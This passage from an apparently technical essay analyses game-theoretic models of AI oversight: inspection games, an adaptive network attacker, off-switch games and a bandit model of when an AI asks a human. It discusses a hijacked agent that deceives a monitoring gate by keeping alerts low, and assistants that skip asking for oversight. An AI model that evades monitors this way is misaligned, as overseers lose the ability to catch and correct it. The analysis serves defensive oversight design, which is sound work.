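Deterrence requires the party to have something to lose. If the party gains g from an undetected violation and loses l when caught, the inspector has to check with probability g/(g + l). An attacker who can send another letter might lose only a quarter of what an undetected violation gains, and the required rate would be 80%. Imperfect checks also raise the rate. If a check finds only 80% of violations, the 10% rate in the original example becomes 12.5%.

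### An attacker who chooses when to strike

In the network-intrusion POMDP described earlier, an intrusion begins at random and the attacker follows a script. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* turns this model into a one-sided zero-sum game in which the attacker decides when to start the intrusion and when to stop it. The defender has up to seven measures instead of three, and still decides only when to take the next one.

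Against any fixed attacker strategy in this game, the defender has a best response with the same nested threshold structure as before, provided the alerts satisfy the same TP2 condition. The attacker also has a best response with thresholds if the defender uses such thresholds and the attacker always attacks when the defender is certain that no intrusion is under way. The attacker then starts an intrusion only while the defender's belief that one is under way is below one threshold, and stops once that belief reaches another.

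The theorem doesn't show that fixed thresholds form an equilibrium. To approximate one, Hammar and Stadler used fictitious play, which works as follows.

1. Give both players random thresholds.
2. Use T-SPSA to learn each player's best response to the other's current strategy.
3. Replace each player's strategy with a random mixture of all the best responses it has learned so far.
4. Repeat until neither player could gain much by switching to a new best response.

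The defender ends up choosing at random among sets of thresholds, so the attacker can't be sure which belief will trigger a response.

Hammar and Stadler estimated the alert probabilities from 23,000 half-minute steps on the copied company network. They ran 500 rounds of fictitious play, which took about five hours, and repeated this with four random seeds. By the end, neither player could gain much by switching strategies, in simulation or on the copied network. Two fixed rules, one that responds to any alert and one based on the intrusion detection system Snort, did worse and worse as the attacker adapted, while the learned defender improved. The learned defender also blocked more of the attacker's traffic than either rule, and only slightly more client traffic than the Snort rule.

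According to the computed values, the attacker does best when the defender puts the probability of an intrusion at about 25%. The attacker gains from the defender's uncertainty, but a more suspicious defender might take all its defensive measures before the attack begins. When the defender is certain of an intrusion, the attacker's best move is to give up.

These results are good evidence that fixed rules are vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. They don't show how much the game adds to a POMDP, because Hammar and Stadler didn't test the thresholds from their earlier POMDP against the adaptive attacker. The attacker was also limited to choosing its timing. Once an intrusion began, the program drew attacks at random from a list, so the attacker couldn't switch to methods that raise fewer alerts. The hijacked agent in the opening example deceives the gate by making that switch.

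### Partners who know different things

A party can adapt to the policy without being hostile. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to allow or stop the action. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows what it is, so the assistant's best choice is to wait. The human also knows everything the assistant knows.

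*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that last assumption and gives each player its own observation of a hidden state. The players still share one payoff, and the human is rational. The game lasts one step, waiting does not reduce the payoff, and both players know the rules.

In the paper's main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

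| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. She does best to allow the code to run on version 2.0 and stop it on 1.0, for an expected payoff of 1. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human acts as before, and the expected payoff rises to 7/4. When the assistant waits, she can now infer that the code is modern, which is when her knowledge matters most.

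Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observation adds nothing to the human's, always waiting is among the best policies. If the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to wait. However, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The pair can use her extra knowledge to avoid the single worst combination and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant doesn't wait with that kind of code. Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less.

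Communication has similar effects. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, it can always wait without loss. But if its messages are limited, allowing one more message can change the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Better information and more messages never lower the best achievable payoff, so a designer can't rely on maximising the payoff to produce an assistant that waits.

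The guarantee about information also depends on the human understanding what it means when the assistant waits. If she ignores what the assistant's choice reveals, giving her more information can lower the payoff.

### Repeated requests for oversight

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies repeated decisions between an AI that knows how good its proposal is and a human who knows how much she values each outcome. In each round, the AI either goes ahead or asks. At the same time, the human decides whether she would trust the proposal or step in if asked. She can't stop an AI that doesn't ask. The two share one reward, minus penalties for asking and stepping in. The game is a contextual bandit, which means that a new situation is drawn each round, unaffected by past actions.

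In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. The operator values this at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, but the robot's sensors have already detected damage. Without that information, the proposal is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her, so she would trust it. She would step in only if she put the chance of damage above 34%.

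If she ignores what a request reveals, the robot gains nothing by asking. Asking costs 100 and she would let the robot proceed anyway, so the robot goes ahead and brings down the stack. If they have agreed that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, a request tells her to stop it. Let b be the robot's probability that the operator minds the damage enough to stop the robot. Asking about a damaged shelf is then worthwhile when

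b > cost of asking / (harm avoided − cost of stepping in)

In the example, stepping in is free, so b must exceed 100/840, or about 0.12. The robot estimates b at 0.5. Before anyone has checked the shelf, the agreement is therefore worth an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more than always going ahead. The operator's 30% estimate affects the size of this gain but not whether the robot should ask, because the robot asks only when it knows of damage.

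Over several rounds, an operator who ignores requests can still learn from what happens. With a damaged shelf, 90% of attempts end in an accident that could not happen with a sound one, so she would usually learn of the damage by having an accident on the first attempt. Tong also analyses an operator who takes a request into account one round late. If the robot asks in every round when it knows of damage, responding late is better than always going ahead as long as b exceeds the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor, which is 0.125 for a discount factor of 0.95. Tong doesn't claim that either approach is the best policy over many rounds.

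The exact thresholds assume two types of human, two types of proposal, independent beliefs about them, and a human who can only accept or stop the proposal. Tong leaves open the extension to a full POMDP, in which a physical state persists between rounds and only the AI knows the state's transition probabilities. A request would then affect the next state, both parties' beliefs, and later chances to correct a mistake. The invented gate has this difficulty because hijacking persists between rounds and a refusal restarts the session.

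A gate that accepts requests for confirmation could treat them as observations, but their probabilities would depend on what the agent and the gate had agreed. The agent and the gate must also share a reward. A hijacked agent has no reason to ask about a damaging email, so the absence of a request is evidence of safety only if the agent is honest.

### When a POMDP is still enough

The simplest argument for keeping the POMDP is that much harm isn't strategic. If a model update makes an agent careless, the agent's mistakes don't change in response to the gate's thresholds. Modeling such faults as a game against an all-knowing opponent would make the gate needlessly strict.

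An attacker who plants an instruction in one letter and never learns what happened to it can't adapt to the policy. This offers only limited protection, because an attacker who sends hundreds of letters can see which ones work. An agent that gets an explanation with every refusal learns even faster.

If the attacker adapts, the company can keep the POMDP and plan with a worst-case observation model, as in a robust POMDP. Suppose it believes that attackers can push the monitor's hit rate no lower than 30%, since a hijacked agent that always behaves normally does no damage. A quiet reading then divides the odds of harm by only 1.3 instead of 4.5. If the gate uses this figure, p climbs slowly through a run of quiet readings, and under the one-step rule the gate mitigates at the fifth in a row. Long good behaviour no longer makes the gate less likely to mitigate, but honest agents occasionally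 lose an attachment. If the company's set of models included everything the attacker could do, finding the best worst-case policy would amount to solving the zero-sum game.

The POMDP is hardest to justify when attackers are persistent and can observe the gate's decisions. Its probabilities then come from attacks designed for an older policy and may go out of date as soon as the new policy takes effect. Re-estimating them every month doesn't solve this. In the inspection game, an inspector who sees no violations and concludes that the party is honest will stop checking, and the violations will return.

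Keeping the thresholds and adding random checks below them lets a company apply the main lesson of the inspection game without solving a larger game. Mitigating a random tenth of the emails that the gate would otherwise approve loses an average of 0.4 per email in a benign session, out of the 10 that an ordinary email earns. A hijacked agent that avoids suspicious behavior to keep p low would still face a one-in-ten chance at each step that the gate limits its email and reminds it of its task.
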